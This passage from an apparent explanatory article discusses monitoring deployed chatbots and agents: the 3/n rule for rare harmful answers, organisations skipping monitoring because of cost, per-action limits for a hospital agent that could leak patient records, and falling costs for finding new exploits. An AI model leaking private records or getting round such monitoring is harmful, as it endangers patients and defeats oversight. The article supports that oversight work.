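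By the 3/n rule, a chatbot that gives no harmful answers in 3,000 random test prompts could still plausibly give up to 1,000 a day if it receives a million prompts daily. The developer will learn of these answers only if someone monitors the chatbot's output.

How much monitoring is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failure would do. Workshop participants told NIST that some organisations avoid monitoring because of the expense, especially for agents that work on long tasks. A monthly check could be enough for a film recommender. A hospital agent that can send patient records needs automatic limits on each action, because even an hourly review would find a leak only after the records had been sent.

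The economic goal is also getting harder to meet. Vassilev wants finding a new exploit to cost more than attackers can spend, but in AISI's network test, the cost of work that once needed a skilled team fell to $168. An update schedule that was fast enough when an expert needed a month to find a new attack will be too slow if a model can find one overnight.
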